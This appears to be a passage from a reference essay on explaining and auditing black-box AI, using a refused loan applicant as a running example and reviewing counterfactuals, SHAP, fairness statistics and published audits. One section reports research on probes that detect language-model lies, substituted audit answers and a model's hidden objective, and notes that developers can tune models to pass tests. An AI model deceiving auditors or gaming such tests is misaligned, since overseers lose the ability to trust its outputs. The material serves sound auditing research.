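- there is at least one other application, *x*₂, for which *G* is also correct to within that margin and *b*(*x*₂) differs from *b*(*x*₁).

This definition does not refer to the model's internal workings, so "The model refuses people whose debts exceed 40 per cent of their income" would qualify if it were accurate.

The rule explains the model's output, not the world the model describes. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but not the other way round. Buijsman points out that if a program calculates heights from shadows, however, the shadow explains the program's answer. Similarly, the woman's postcode may explain her score without affecting whether she would repay.

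The definition also requires a general rule, which makes it stricter than it looks. Telling the woman that she would have passed with less debt helps her only because it suggests a rule about debt and income. Some true counterfactuals suggest no sensible rule. Buijsman mentions an image classifier that labelled a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but classified it correctly when the shovel was red or blue.

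Experiments on users give this some support. Van der Waa and colleagues tested explanations of a system that advised on insulin doses. People who saw two contrasting cases for each decision were no better than people who saw no explanation at identifying the factor that mattered or predicting the system's advice. Those who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor but not at predicting the advice, perhaps because each rule covered only one decision. Chromik and colleagues found that people who see several single-case explanations generalise from them, typically incorrectly.

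A behavioural rule may still be a rather poor explanation. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, treat explanation as a matter of degree. They count "The car accelerated because Mary pressed the gas pedal" as an explanation, but a shallow one. An account of the engine would be deeper because it would also cover what happens when the fuel runs out. To explain anything at all, they say, a rule must hold throughout some range of cases around the actual one. A formula that is right at a few scattered points and wrong everywhere between them explains nothing. An auditor who fitted a rule to three versions of the woman's application would not yet have shown that the rule holds throughout such a range.

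### The case that it only describes

Many philosophers of science think that explaining an outcome also requires identifying the parts that produce it and showing how they work together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that a correct statement of how output depends on input has too little detail to describe a mechanism. Drug trials have the same limitation, since they can show that a drug works without showing how. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the mechanistic standard to neural networks, where explaining a decision means finding the neurons, layers or circuits that drive it and working out what each contributes.

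In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that knowing a system's mechanism matters in practice, because explanations of single outputs do not tell anyone how the system will behave in new situations. Their example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that no one could have foreseen this through ordinary reliability testing. It is correct to say that the label influenced the result, but this does not explain why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers who examined the model found neurons that responded to both images and text, which explained the error and made similar errors easy to predict.

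A tester who happened to think of labelling fruit would have found the fault without examining the model's internals. But testers cannot try every possible input, and if they understand the mechanism, they know which ones are worth trying. Kästner and Crook imagine a similar weakness in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

Woodward's own paper contains a related difficulty for anyone who wants to explain a system only from outside. He compares two sets of equations for the same four quantities. *U*, *V*, *U*′ and *V*′ stand for unmeasured influences, and the *a*'s and *b*'s are fixed coefficients:

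- System A: *X*₃ = *b*₃₁*X*₁ + *b*₃₄*X*₄ + *U* and *X*₄ = *b*₄₂*X*₂ + *b*₄₃*X*₃ + *V*
- System B: *X*₃ = *a*₃₁*X*₁ + *a*₃₂*X*₂ + *U*′ and *X*₄ = *a*₄₁*X*₁ + *a*₄₂*X*₂ + *V*′

In System A, *X*₃ and *X*₄ influence each other. In System B they depend only on *X*₁ and *X*₂. With suitable coefficients, the two systems imply the same statistics and respond in the same way to changes in *X*₁ or *X*₂. They respond differently when someone sets *X*₃ or *X*₄ directly. Setting *X*₃, for example, changes *X*₄ in System A but not in System B. Woodward concludes that the system that correctly predicts the results of more interventions gives the better explanation. An auditor with black-box access can change only the inputs, *X*₁ and *X*₂, so she cannot tell which system she has.

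Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and causal understanding*, discusses a similar criticism by Chou and colleagues, who concluded from their review that counterfactual explanations of AI do not clearly provide causal understanding. They attribute this to the framework in which researchers have developed the method, so the criticism may not apply to every use of counterfactuals.

The two cases are compatible if they address different questions. An accurate rule about debt and income explains why the model refused the woman, and she can check her figures against it or argue that it is unfair. It does not explain how the model works. The auditor would also need more tests, or access to the model's internals, to show that the model applies the same rule to very different applicants. Calling the rule a mere description seems too harsh, but an auditor who presents it as the model's reasoning claims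 more than her evidence supports.

### Two systems with the same outputs

Suppose two banks use models whose scores match for every possible application. One model compares debt with income. The other sorts applicants into hidden categories, one of which amounts to "foolhardy", and then scores the categories. Zednik thinks a real credit model is likely to form abstract categories like these.

Hupkes and colleagues, whose experiment Zednik describes, studied neural networks that evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network could work out the innermost bracket first (2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1). Or it could go from left to right, dropping the brackets and switching signs where necessary (5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1). Both methods give the same answer, so correct answers alone could not show which one a network used. After reading the 3, however,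 a network that starts with the innermost bracket should hold the value −1, and one that goes from left to right should hold 6. The researchers trained a second network to read such values from the first one's activations, and the results fitted the left-to-right method better.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal steps. "Applicants with debts above 40 per cent of income are refused" could be true of both banks, but "The model compares debt with income" is true of only one. An auditor working from outside can support only the first kind of claim, which is about outputs.

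For most purposes the woman loses nothing by this, because both banks would refuse her and the same changes to her application would help her at either. The difference matters if the hidden category stands for something like ethnicity. Robbins's example of the police officer shows that a bad reason can spoil a decision that is otherwise correct, and here an outside auditor could not tell which bank had the bad reason. In practice the auditor also never sees every possible output, so two models that agree on all the test applications may disagree on the next one.

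### A weight file nobody can read

Now suppose the software company publishes its model's weights. The file is complete and accurate, but no one can tell from it why the model refused the woman.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare people who study neural networks to a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe but had no theory of how the whole behaves. Creel argues that a person with the weights and an image could trace every neuron's response in a smaller network and predict how it would classify the image, yet still not know why the network got it right or how much each neuron had contributed. *Seeing without knowing*, an article on the limits of transparency, criticises the assumption that seeing a system is enough to understand and govern it.

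Zednik, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, defines opacity as relative to a person, so a system is opaque only to someone who lacks the knowledge relevant to her. Publishing the weights ends the company's secrecy and may help researchers, but by this definition the model remains as opaque to the woman as before.

### A true explanation its recipient cannot use

Finally, suppose that an auditor with full access works out exactly why the model refused the woman. The reason is an interaction among eleven inputs, and the auditor sends her a correct formula for it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, and the woman has received one for theorists.

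Creel argues that a step-by-step record of a diagnostic program's calculations would be useless to doctors. They get more from LIME, a tool that fits a simple model to a complicated one around a single case. LIME lists the few factors that mattered most, such as sneezing and headache for a diagnosis of flu. The diagnostic program never used such a list to reach its diagnosis, so the list doesn't describe the mechanism. But it can still accurately show which symptoms the diagnosis depended on, and a doctor can compare those with what she knows about flu.

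Simpler language does not always solve the problem. If the woman received a clear letter the day after the appeal deadline, she would understand the refusal but be unable to challenge it.

### The five conditions

The weight file shows that information can be accurate and public without answering anyone's question. The two banks show that an explanation must be true of the system at the level it is meant to describe. The formula and the late letter show that it must reach the right person in a form she can use and in time for her to act on it. These points all concern intelligibility, but the principle also requires accountability, and none of these explanations identifies anyone who answers for the model.

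An audit output therefore meets the requirement of explicability if it:

1. answers a how or why question,
2. is true of the system in use,
3. reaches the person owed it,
4. lets that person act, and
5. names who is responsible.

These conditions are this reference's own synthesis and not an established standard. Someone who started from other cases might draw up a different list.

One objection to all of these conditions is that human decision-makers often fail them too and are still allowed to decide, so it seems unfair to demand more of AI. According to Zednik, Zerilli and colleagues deny that opacity stops anyone except developers from doing their job. He replies that they overlook how many different people deal with a system and how much their needs differ. His reply is fair but limited, and whether there is a double standard depends on the condition.

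An explicability requirement can be met by explaining why a system made a decision, without explaining the mechanism that produced it, and a behavioural rule can supply that explanation. Always demanding a mechanism would be unfair, since nobody asks a loan officer to explain how her brain reached a decision. Requiring a reason is fair, even though juries in many countries give none for their verdicts and loan officers have turned people down on a hunch. A defendant has at least heard the evidence and the arguments, while a loan applicant has heard nothing, and a hunch is a poor ground for refusal whoever has it.

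**Being true of the system in use.** Here AI does face a stricter test than people, whose stated reasons are often not what caused their decisions. One justification is that a loan officer who gives a reason commits herself to it, and her manager can hold her to it in the next case, whereas an explanation tool's report doesn't bind the model's later decisions. Another is that a model is much easier to test than a person, because an auditor can submit the same application a thousand times with small changes. The test must allow for approximation, as Buijsman's margin of error does, and the auditor must repeat it when the developer updates the model.

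An explanation should reach the person who is owed it. Before banks used AI, an applicant who received an uninformative form letter could at least ask to speak to the officer who had refused her, and the officer knew something about the case. If the bank bought its model, the only people who could find out the reason may work for another company. Cheon suggests that regulators may ask for explanations on behalf of the people affected. That can help, but if the explanation stays with the regulator, the applicant knows no more than before. If it isn't safe to give her all of it, for instance because it would expose another customer's data, she could receive the part that concerns her.

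The explanation must also make some reasonable step possible for the person affected, such as correcting an error, contesting the decision, changing plans or applying elsewhere, with an adviser's help if necessary. Requiring a route to success would ask too much, because human decisions often don't offer one. A candidate who loses a job to someone better qualified may learn the true reason and be no closer to getting the job. More is at stake with a model than with a single officer, because several banks may have bought the same model. An applicant misjudged by one officer can try another bank, but one misjudged by the model may meet the same mistake at each bank that uses it.

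Large organisations are good at hiding who made a decision, with or without AI, which is a reason to demand more of them rather than to demand less of AI. When a loan officer refuses an application, it is at least clear who refused it and who employs her. If a model refuses it, the bank can blame the software company, and the software company can blame the bank's cut-off score or the data. The bank can name the person who approved the model's use without understanding how the model works, so the difficulty of interpreting neural networks is no excuse for failing to name them.

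## What an auditor can learn by questioning a closed system

An auditor with black-box access to the credit model can use its outputs in four main ways. She can compare approval rates across groups, search for a change to an application that would have reversed a refusal, build a simpler model that imitates the original, or rank an applicant's details by their influence on the score. She cannot look inside the model because the software company will not let her, but someone who has the weights and cannot interpret them can use the same methods.

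### Comparing groups

Suppose the auditor runs the model on applications from 500 men and 500 women, and it approves 60 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women. The gap is 10 percentage points, but another 1,000 applications would probably have given a slightly different gap. The standard error of the gap is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.031

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 6 points at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 16 points. She would need four times as many applications to halve the margin.

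A margin of this size can affect whether a model is found to comply with a rule. Regulators have set numerical thresholds for some fairness standards. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If the bank applied the guideline to loans, the model would pass, because 50 ÷ 60 is 0.83, which is above 0.8. But the sampling error allows a true ratio anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93, so the auditor could not tell whether the model complies.

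The auditor also has to choose which measure to compare. Some US courts use a tool called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS discriminated against Black defendants, because its rate of false alarms differed by race. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, calibration, under which a given score should correspond to the same rate of reoffending in every group. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a statistical analysis that supported both claims. The two sides disagreed about which measure a fair tool should satisfy, and an auditor cannot settle that by querying the tool.

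Auditors also look for failures that should never happen, such as a decision that breaks one of the bank's own lending rules. Suppose the auditor sends 3,000 queries and finds none. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is still 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.001. She therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of about 0.1 per cent, which would mean 200 failures a year at a bank with 200,000 annual applications. More generally, the rule of three says that after *n* tests without a failure, the rate could still be about 3 ÷ *n*.

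The rule of three assumes that the queries are independent and representative of the applications the bank receives. Three thousand variations on one application would not meet these assumptions. Even a good sample can become unrepresentative, because applicants, or how they fill in the form, can change after the bank starts using the model.

A group comparison can show that outcomes differ, but not why. Women in the sample may have had lower incomes, or the model may treat otherwise identical applications differently by sex. The auditor can test the second possibility by resubmitting each application with only the sex changed. If no decision changes, the model may still rely on something that differs between men and women, such as part-time work. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes that group measures don't identify the responsible factors or give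 a result for any single decision.

### Searching for a change that would have reversed the decision

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people counterfactual explanations, such as "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." They argued that these can help someone understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without explaining the system's internal logic.

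Imagine that the model that refused the woman were very simple and used only two inputs, both in thousands of euros:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt, with approval at 40 or more

Her income is 35 and her debt is 12, so her score is 70 − 36 = 34, and the bank refuses her. The auditor does not know the rule and sees only approvals and refusals. She changes one input at a time:

| Income | Debt | Score (hidden from the auditor) | Answer |
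|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 12 | 34 | Refused |
| 35 | 6 | 52 | Approved |
| 35 | 9 | 43 | Approved |
| 35 | 10.5 | 38.5 | Refused |
| 35 | 10 | 40 | Approved |
| 37 | 12 | 38 | Refused |
| 38 | 12 | 40 | Approved |

The auditor can locate the threshold to within 100 euros in seven queries by repeatedly halving the range between a debt that fails and one that passes. She can then tell the woman that either a debt of 10,000 euros or an income of 38,000 would have been enough. Both statements are true of the model, but smaller changes to income and debt together would also have worked, such as an income of 36,500 euros with a debt of 11,000.

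The auditor cannot recover the scale of the score, because a rule of 4 × income − 6 × debt with a threshold of 80 would produce the same decisions. This gap is harmless, but a more serious one is that two thresholds for one applicant do not establish how the model treats anyone else. They suggest that 1,500 euros of income makes up for 1,000 euros of debt, which is true for every applicant under this rule. However, a rule that penalised debt more heavily above 20,000 euros would have given the same answers.

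The answers also depend on everything the auditor left unchanged. Suppose the model also took off 5 points for anyone who had been in their job for less than a year. The woman has been in hers for longer, so every answer in the table would be the same. If she then changed jobs to earn 38,000 euros, her score would be 76 − 36 − 5 = 35, and the bank would refuse her again. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes this problem. One action can change several inputs, including inputs left out of the explanation.

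They identify other ways in which true advice can fail:

- The bank may retrain the model while the applicant is still paying off her debt. According to Barocas and his co-authors, Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat the explanation as a promise that the bank must keep.
- Moving in the recommended direction may not always help. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more.
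- A change that earns a loan at a high interest rate may not earn one at a rate the applicant would accept.

An auditor can test for the second and third problems by querying more points and asking for the rate as well as the decision, but no query can reveal what the next version of the model will do.

Someone also has to decide which change to report. Wachter and colleagues suggest the smallest, after dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much applicants typically differ on that input. If the deviation were 10 for income and 4 for debt, the income change would count as 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 and the debt change as 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, so the explanation would mention income. At a lender where the deviations were 6 and 8, the same changes would count as 0.5 and 0.25, and the explanation would mention debt. Neither calculation accounts for which change would be easier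 for the woman. Barocas and colleagues point out that choosing what to report gives the lender considerable power over what she hears, since it could pick the explanation that suits its own profits. An independent auditor could limit that power by reporting several changes and explaining the selection.

However, too many answers would reveal the model. In this example, the woman or a competitor could reconstruct the whole rule from a few more thresholds. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) suggests that the model's owner could prepare a pool of test cases that reveal little about the model, and the auditor would choose the most informative ones. This protects the owner's secrets, but an owner who suspected a fault could leave out the cases that would expose it.

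Counterfactuals can also provide evidence of discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The smallest changes that would have given Black students an average predicted score included changing their race to white, so the network's predictions depended on race. If race had not been among those changes, that would not have shown that it had no effect, because a counterfactual may leave out some of the inputs that affect a decision. If a smaller change in debt is enough to reverse a loan refusal, the search may stop there even though changing the applicant's race would also have reversed it, so the auditor has to test race directly.

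"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" describes a search for small input changes that would alter a model's decision. For a neural network, the search used gradients, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. Despite the paper's title, calculating gradients normally requires access to the model's internals. An auditor limited to queries has to find the changes by trial and error, which is easy with two inputs and much harder with hundreds.

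### Fitting a simpler model

The auditor can also record the model's answers to many applications and fit a stand-in, a simpler model that gives nearly the same answers. The fit measures how closely the stand-in matches the model on the applications she tested. A stand-in that refused everyone with a debt above 10 would match the model for every applicant with an income of 35. But it would wrongly refuse someone with an income of 50 and a debt of 15, whose true score is 55, and wrongly approve someone with an income of 25 and a debt of 5, whose true score is 35.

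According to Wachter and colleagues, stand-ins trade off how closely they match the model, how easy they are to understand, and how wide a range of cases they cover. The rule about debt is easy to understand and accurate for a narrow group. A stand-in that is accurate for every applicant may be too complicated to understand.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability. They then made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden jump in predicted risk with no medical basis. The language model GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times and could see only its predictions.

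The stand-ins it wrote reproduced an average of 97.6 per cent of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9 per cent for those an analyst fitted by a standard method. But they had a median of 128 terms, while the analyst's had 42. Liu and Yang concede that a clinician could not take in such a description at a glance. It can describe the system in use accurately and still not help a patient, just as the eleven-input formula did not help the loan applicant.

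The stand-ins were more useful for finding faults. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and the only flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors. A purpose-written script found all 24 flaws. However, the researchers wrote the script knowing which kinds of flaw to look for, and their instructions to GPT-6 Astra named the same kinds. The experiment therefore did not test how well either would find a fault nobody had anticipated, such as the asthma error in the pneumonia model.

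False alarms were common. The audits produced 1,089 reports of problems that Liu and Yang could check against the models, and 60 per cent failed the check. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to pass, while 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. When a model had a planted flaw, it was nearly always at the top of the list of reported problems. But most audits of models without a planted flaw also produced a list, and the first item was a real problem of the required size in only 6 of 21 cases. A regulator who received such a list would have to query the model again before acting on it.

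A faithful stand-in can also mislead people about the world. From the unflawed models, GPT-6 Astra extracted 601 relationships that doctors would not have expected, and only 11 per cent held for patients who joined the trial later. The rest were mostly noise that the models had learned. If a bank's stand-in contained a rule that people with two phone numbers default more often, the rule might explain the woman's score accurately and still be a bad reason to refuse her.

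### Ranking the inputs

SHAP, one of the most widely used explanation tools, compares an applicant's score with the average score of a comparison group and divides the difference among her inputs. An auditor can then rank the inputs by their shares. For the simple credit rule, each input's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average for that input.

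The ranking depends on the comparison group. Barocas and colleagues note that the official commentary on US credit rules offers lenders two ways to identify the main reasons for a refusal: comparing the applicant with all applicants, or with those who only just passed. Suppose the averages are as follows:

| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
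| All applicants | 45 | 8 | 2 × (35 − 45) = −20 | −3 × (12 − 8) = −12 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 32 | 8 | 2 × (35 − 32) = +6 | −3 × (12 − 8) = −12 |

The woman's income is her main problem when she is compared with all applicants, but it counts in her favour when she is compared with those who only just passed, and her debt is then the only problem. Both calculations are correct, so an auditor who ranks these factors has to report the comparison group too.

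With models more complicated than this one, the woman may not be able to learn from a ranking what to change. Suppose a model gives the same score to everyone who earns between 30,000 and 60,000 euros and a higher score to those who earn more. SHAP would count her income of 35,000 against her, yet a raise of 5,000 would not change her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than guessing whether a change in an input would raise or lower the output. The result does not apply to simple linear rules like the one in the earlier example. The paper recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly, which is how the auditor found the thresholds for debt and income.

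Rankings are also unstable when inputs are closely related. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) discusses a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. If the bank retrains the model repeatedly on the same data from different random starting points, SHAP may rank income first about half the time and the ratio first the other half. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. Averaging over many retrained models gives a stable result, but only by treating some inputs as tied. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had unstable rankings.

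The woman's ranking is still correct, since SHAP accurately describes the model that scored her. But the reason in her letter may be partly an accident of training, and she could receive a different one next year with the same finances. The choice of model has a similar effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions and found that 76.8 per cent of the pairs differed on at least one of the three most important inputs. In some cases, sex was among the top three inputs for only one of the two models, so an audit based on rankings would have raised a concern about only that model.

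SHAP is particularly weak at tracing discrimination. When a model uses both race and postcode, SHAP may divide the influence between them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that this result can be technically correct and still mislead people about the source of the discrimination. An auditor who suspects that postcode is standing in for race would do better to change each input and observe how the decisions change.

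### The argument over how much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors cannot try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and their choices bias the results. They also cannot study a system's parts separately. A model can pass a statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to pass it without fixing the fault. Explanations from black-box tools often misidentify what caused a decision. Even when an audit finds a real problem, the audit does little to help the developer fix it.

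Cathy O'Neil, who carries out black-box audits through her own company, rejected all five criticisms in *Black box auditing is fine*, a 2024 post on her blog mathbabe. She says she does not guess which inputs matter, because she uses all the historical data she can obtain and looks at how the system treated real people. On the other points, she mostly accepts the facts but denies that they are flaws. She argues that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, while engineers should find out where, and that an auditor who was also paid to make repairs would have a conflict of interest. She considers most explanations of algorithms nonsense, and does not care about a model's reasoning as long as the model consistently passes a good set of tests for discrimination.

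O'Neil has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though her business also gives her experience that many academics lack. Some of her opponents have an interest too, because several of Casper's co-authors worked for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models.

O'Neil's point about historical data is a good one, because past applications are far more representative than invented ones, and the rule of three requires a representative sample. But the auditor must get these records from the bank, and Casper and colleagues class such records as outside-the-box access. O'Neil says that she depends on companies to supply the data or on regulators to insist on it. Her example therefore supports auditing without the weights more than it supports auditing with queries alone. Historical data also cannot cover people who have not applied yet, or the rare inputs that worry Casper and colleagues most.

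The two sides disagree more about what audits are for than about what black-box audits can do. If the purpose is to detect harm to a group, O'Neil's methods may be enough, and her view fits the comparison between AI systems and drugs. She is less convincing when she dismisses the model's reasoning, because a test of outcomes would not catch the racist reason in Robbins's example of the police officer. If she is right that explanations are mostly nonsense, the audits she defends are not meant to meet the demand for intelligibility.

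More access to a system does not always produce a better audit. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small neural networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They planted a relationship in some of the networks and asked GPT-6 Astra to find it. When it had the weights but could not run calculations, it became unreliable at about 3,500 weights. When it could run calculations, it found the relationship every time, in networks of up to 38,401 weights, and it did as well with queries alone as with the weights. In another test, the records omitted some deaths among older women farmers, and GPT-6 Astra found the affected group in all six runs. These networks had at most 20 inputs and the planted effects were large, so the results are weak evidence about whether an auditor could find rare failures in large models, which accept an enormous range of inputs.

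### Measuring what access adds

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested the value of access more systematically. In place of a human auditor they used a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one auditing task. They trained each probe on cases where they knew the right answer and tested it on new ones. They varied three resources:

- Access: at first the probe saw only the model's final output, then also the raw score or word probabilities behind it, and then the model's hidden layers, one by one, starting with the layer nearest the output.
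- Data: how many queries or transcripts the probe could use.
- Computing power: how large the probe was.

Trying many combinations let them test whether an auditor could make up for lacking one resource with another. They ran each combination 64 times to allow for chance.

| Task | What they audited | How they measured success |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers with five inputs | Average error of the estimate |
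| Detect whether an answer really belongs to the query | 1,500 small classifiers with five inputs | How well the probe separates honest answers from substituted ones |
| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | How well the probe separates lies from honest replies |

For the second and third tasks, the measure is the chance that the probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen bad answer than to a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

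**Fairness gaps.** Access to the model's internals reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 4 to 10 points when the probe was reasonably large, and using a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Access to the internals adds little because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information. The auditor who compared 500 men with 500 women would learn more by adding another 1,500 of each than by examining the weights.

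An auditor who measures fairness by querying a model assumes that the answers are genuine. A developer could run the model on a different application from the one she submitted and report that result, so she would be measuring the fairness of answers the model never gave to her queries. Goyal and colleagues simulated this by substituting the answer to a similar input that had received the opposite decision. Probes given only the final yes or no scored about 0.5 at detecting the substitution, no better than chance, regardless of their size or the number of queries, because an approval on its own looks the same whichever application produced it.

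Access made a difference here. On average, seeing the raw score added 0.08 and seeing the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer, which is closest to the input and so probably retains the most information about it, added 0.05. Together these gains bring the average to only about 0.7. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely did. An auditor with the bank's records could also resubmit old applications and compare the answers with the decisions the bank sent out. Even a perfect match would cover only those applications. Establishing that the audited system is the one in use requires a different kind of evidence, such as a cryptographic proof.

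**Lies.** The third task used transcripts in which a language model had either answered truthfully or followed an instruction to deceive. The researchers counted a reply as a lie only if the model gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probes' input included the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

Nearly all the benefit of access came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probes reached 0.92 with one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts, compared with 0.90 with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, they reached 0.98. So a developer who opened only that layer would still give an auditor most of what this test could use. The figures varied between models, though. From the text alone, the probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78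 on Mistral's model, and deeper layers kept adding useful information only for the Mistral model.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. In these new cases, a model denied knowing something after the user had stated a harmful purpose, deliberately changed its answer under similar pressure, or claimed the opposite of its usual description of itself. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the deliberately changed answers, the probes were close to guessing for two of the models, and access to hidden layers made the results slightly worse. More training data often made results worse too. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned features of one kind of lie, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive.

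The experiments may overstate or understate what auditors could achieve. The published comparisons of resources mostly use the best of the 64 runs on the test cases, which makes the probes look better than they would in a typical run. But better probes may exist, so the scores are not an upper limit. The tests also excluded documents, training data and direct access to a model's weights, which can matter a great deal. In a contest that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a language model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

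Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together, based on what the auditor has to find out. A regulator could let an auditor measure a credit model's approval gap from its outputs, but would have to demand more than the outputs before trusting that they are genuine. In lie detection, the researchers could measure how badly their probes did on new kinds of lie because they knew which replies were lies. An auditor looking for deception that nobody has identified yet would not know this, and so could not measure how badly the probes were failing.

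## What past audits of closed systems explained

Auditors of a system already in use rely on whatever records a hospital, an employer or a developer will share, and often no one can confirm whether their conclusions are right. Some have still explained a good deal.

### A health score that predicted costs

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to score patients and find those with the greatest needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these scores. By industry estimates at the time, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

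The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They had the insurance claims that went into each score, the score itself, and what happened to the patient afterwards, including diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. They also knew what the developer had trained the model to predict. This was unusually good outside-the-box access. They did not use the model's weights, and they relied on scores the hospital had already generated for its patients.

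Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for consideration. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients were considerably sicker on average than White patients with the same score. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other laboratory measures were also worse among Black patients. To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair to swap were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

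The developer had left race out of the model's inputs. The researchers found the reason for the disparity by comparing the scores with what patients cost the following year. Black and White patients with the same score cost almost the same amount ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). The developer had trained the model to predict spending, and it did so accurately for both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients, so an accurate prediction of their costs understated how ill they were.

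Obermeyer and colleagues then tested this explanation by training three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each model had to predict. They looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
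| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the prediction target nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients and made cost predictions modestly less accurate. This is close to the kind of intervention Woodward requires of an explanation, although the researchers carried it out on their own models.

Evidence from the real system came later, after the researchers told the manufacturer what they had found. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training process but had it predict a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. When the paper appeared, they were working together on a version for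 future release, and the researchers were not being paid for the work.

The audit by Obermeyer and colleagues is the best case for the view that outsiders can explain a pattern in a closed system, but it is harder to say how much their explanation depended on knowing the training target. They thought that outsiders who lack a model's training data, objective and method "can only guess" at what causes a disparity. Here, cost would not have been difficult to guess. The Society of Actuaries had already compared the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost, and anyone with the hospital's records could have noticed that the scores followed costs more evenly than they followed illness. But a model trained to predict something else, such as visits to specialists, might have produced a similar pattern, and the researchers would have struggled to rule that out. Knowing the target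 allowed them to explain the disparity rather than offer a plausible guess. The target is a single fact about the design, and a developer could disclose it without revealing any code.

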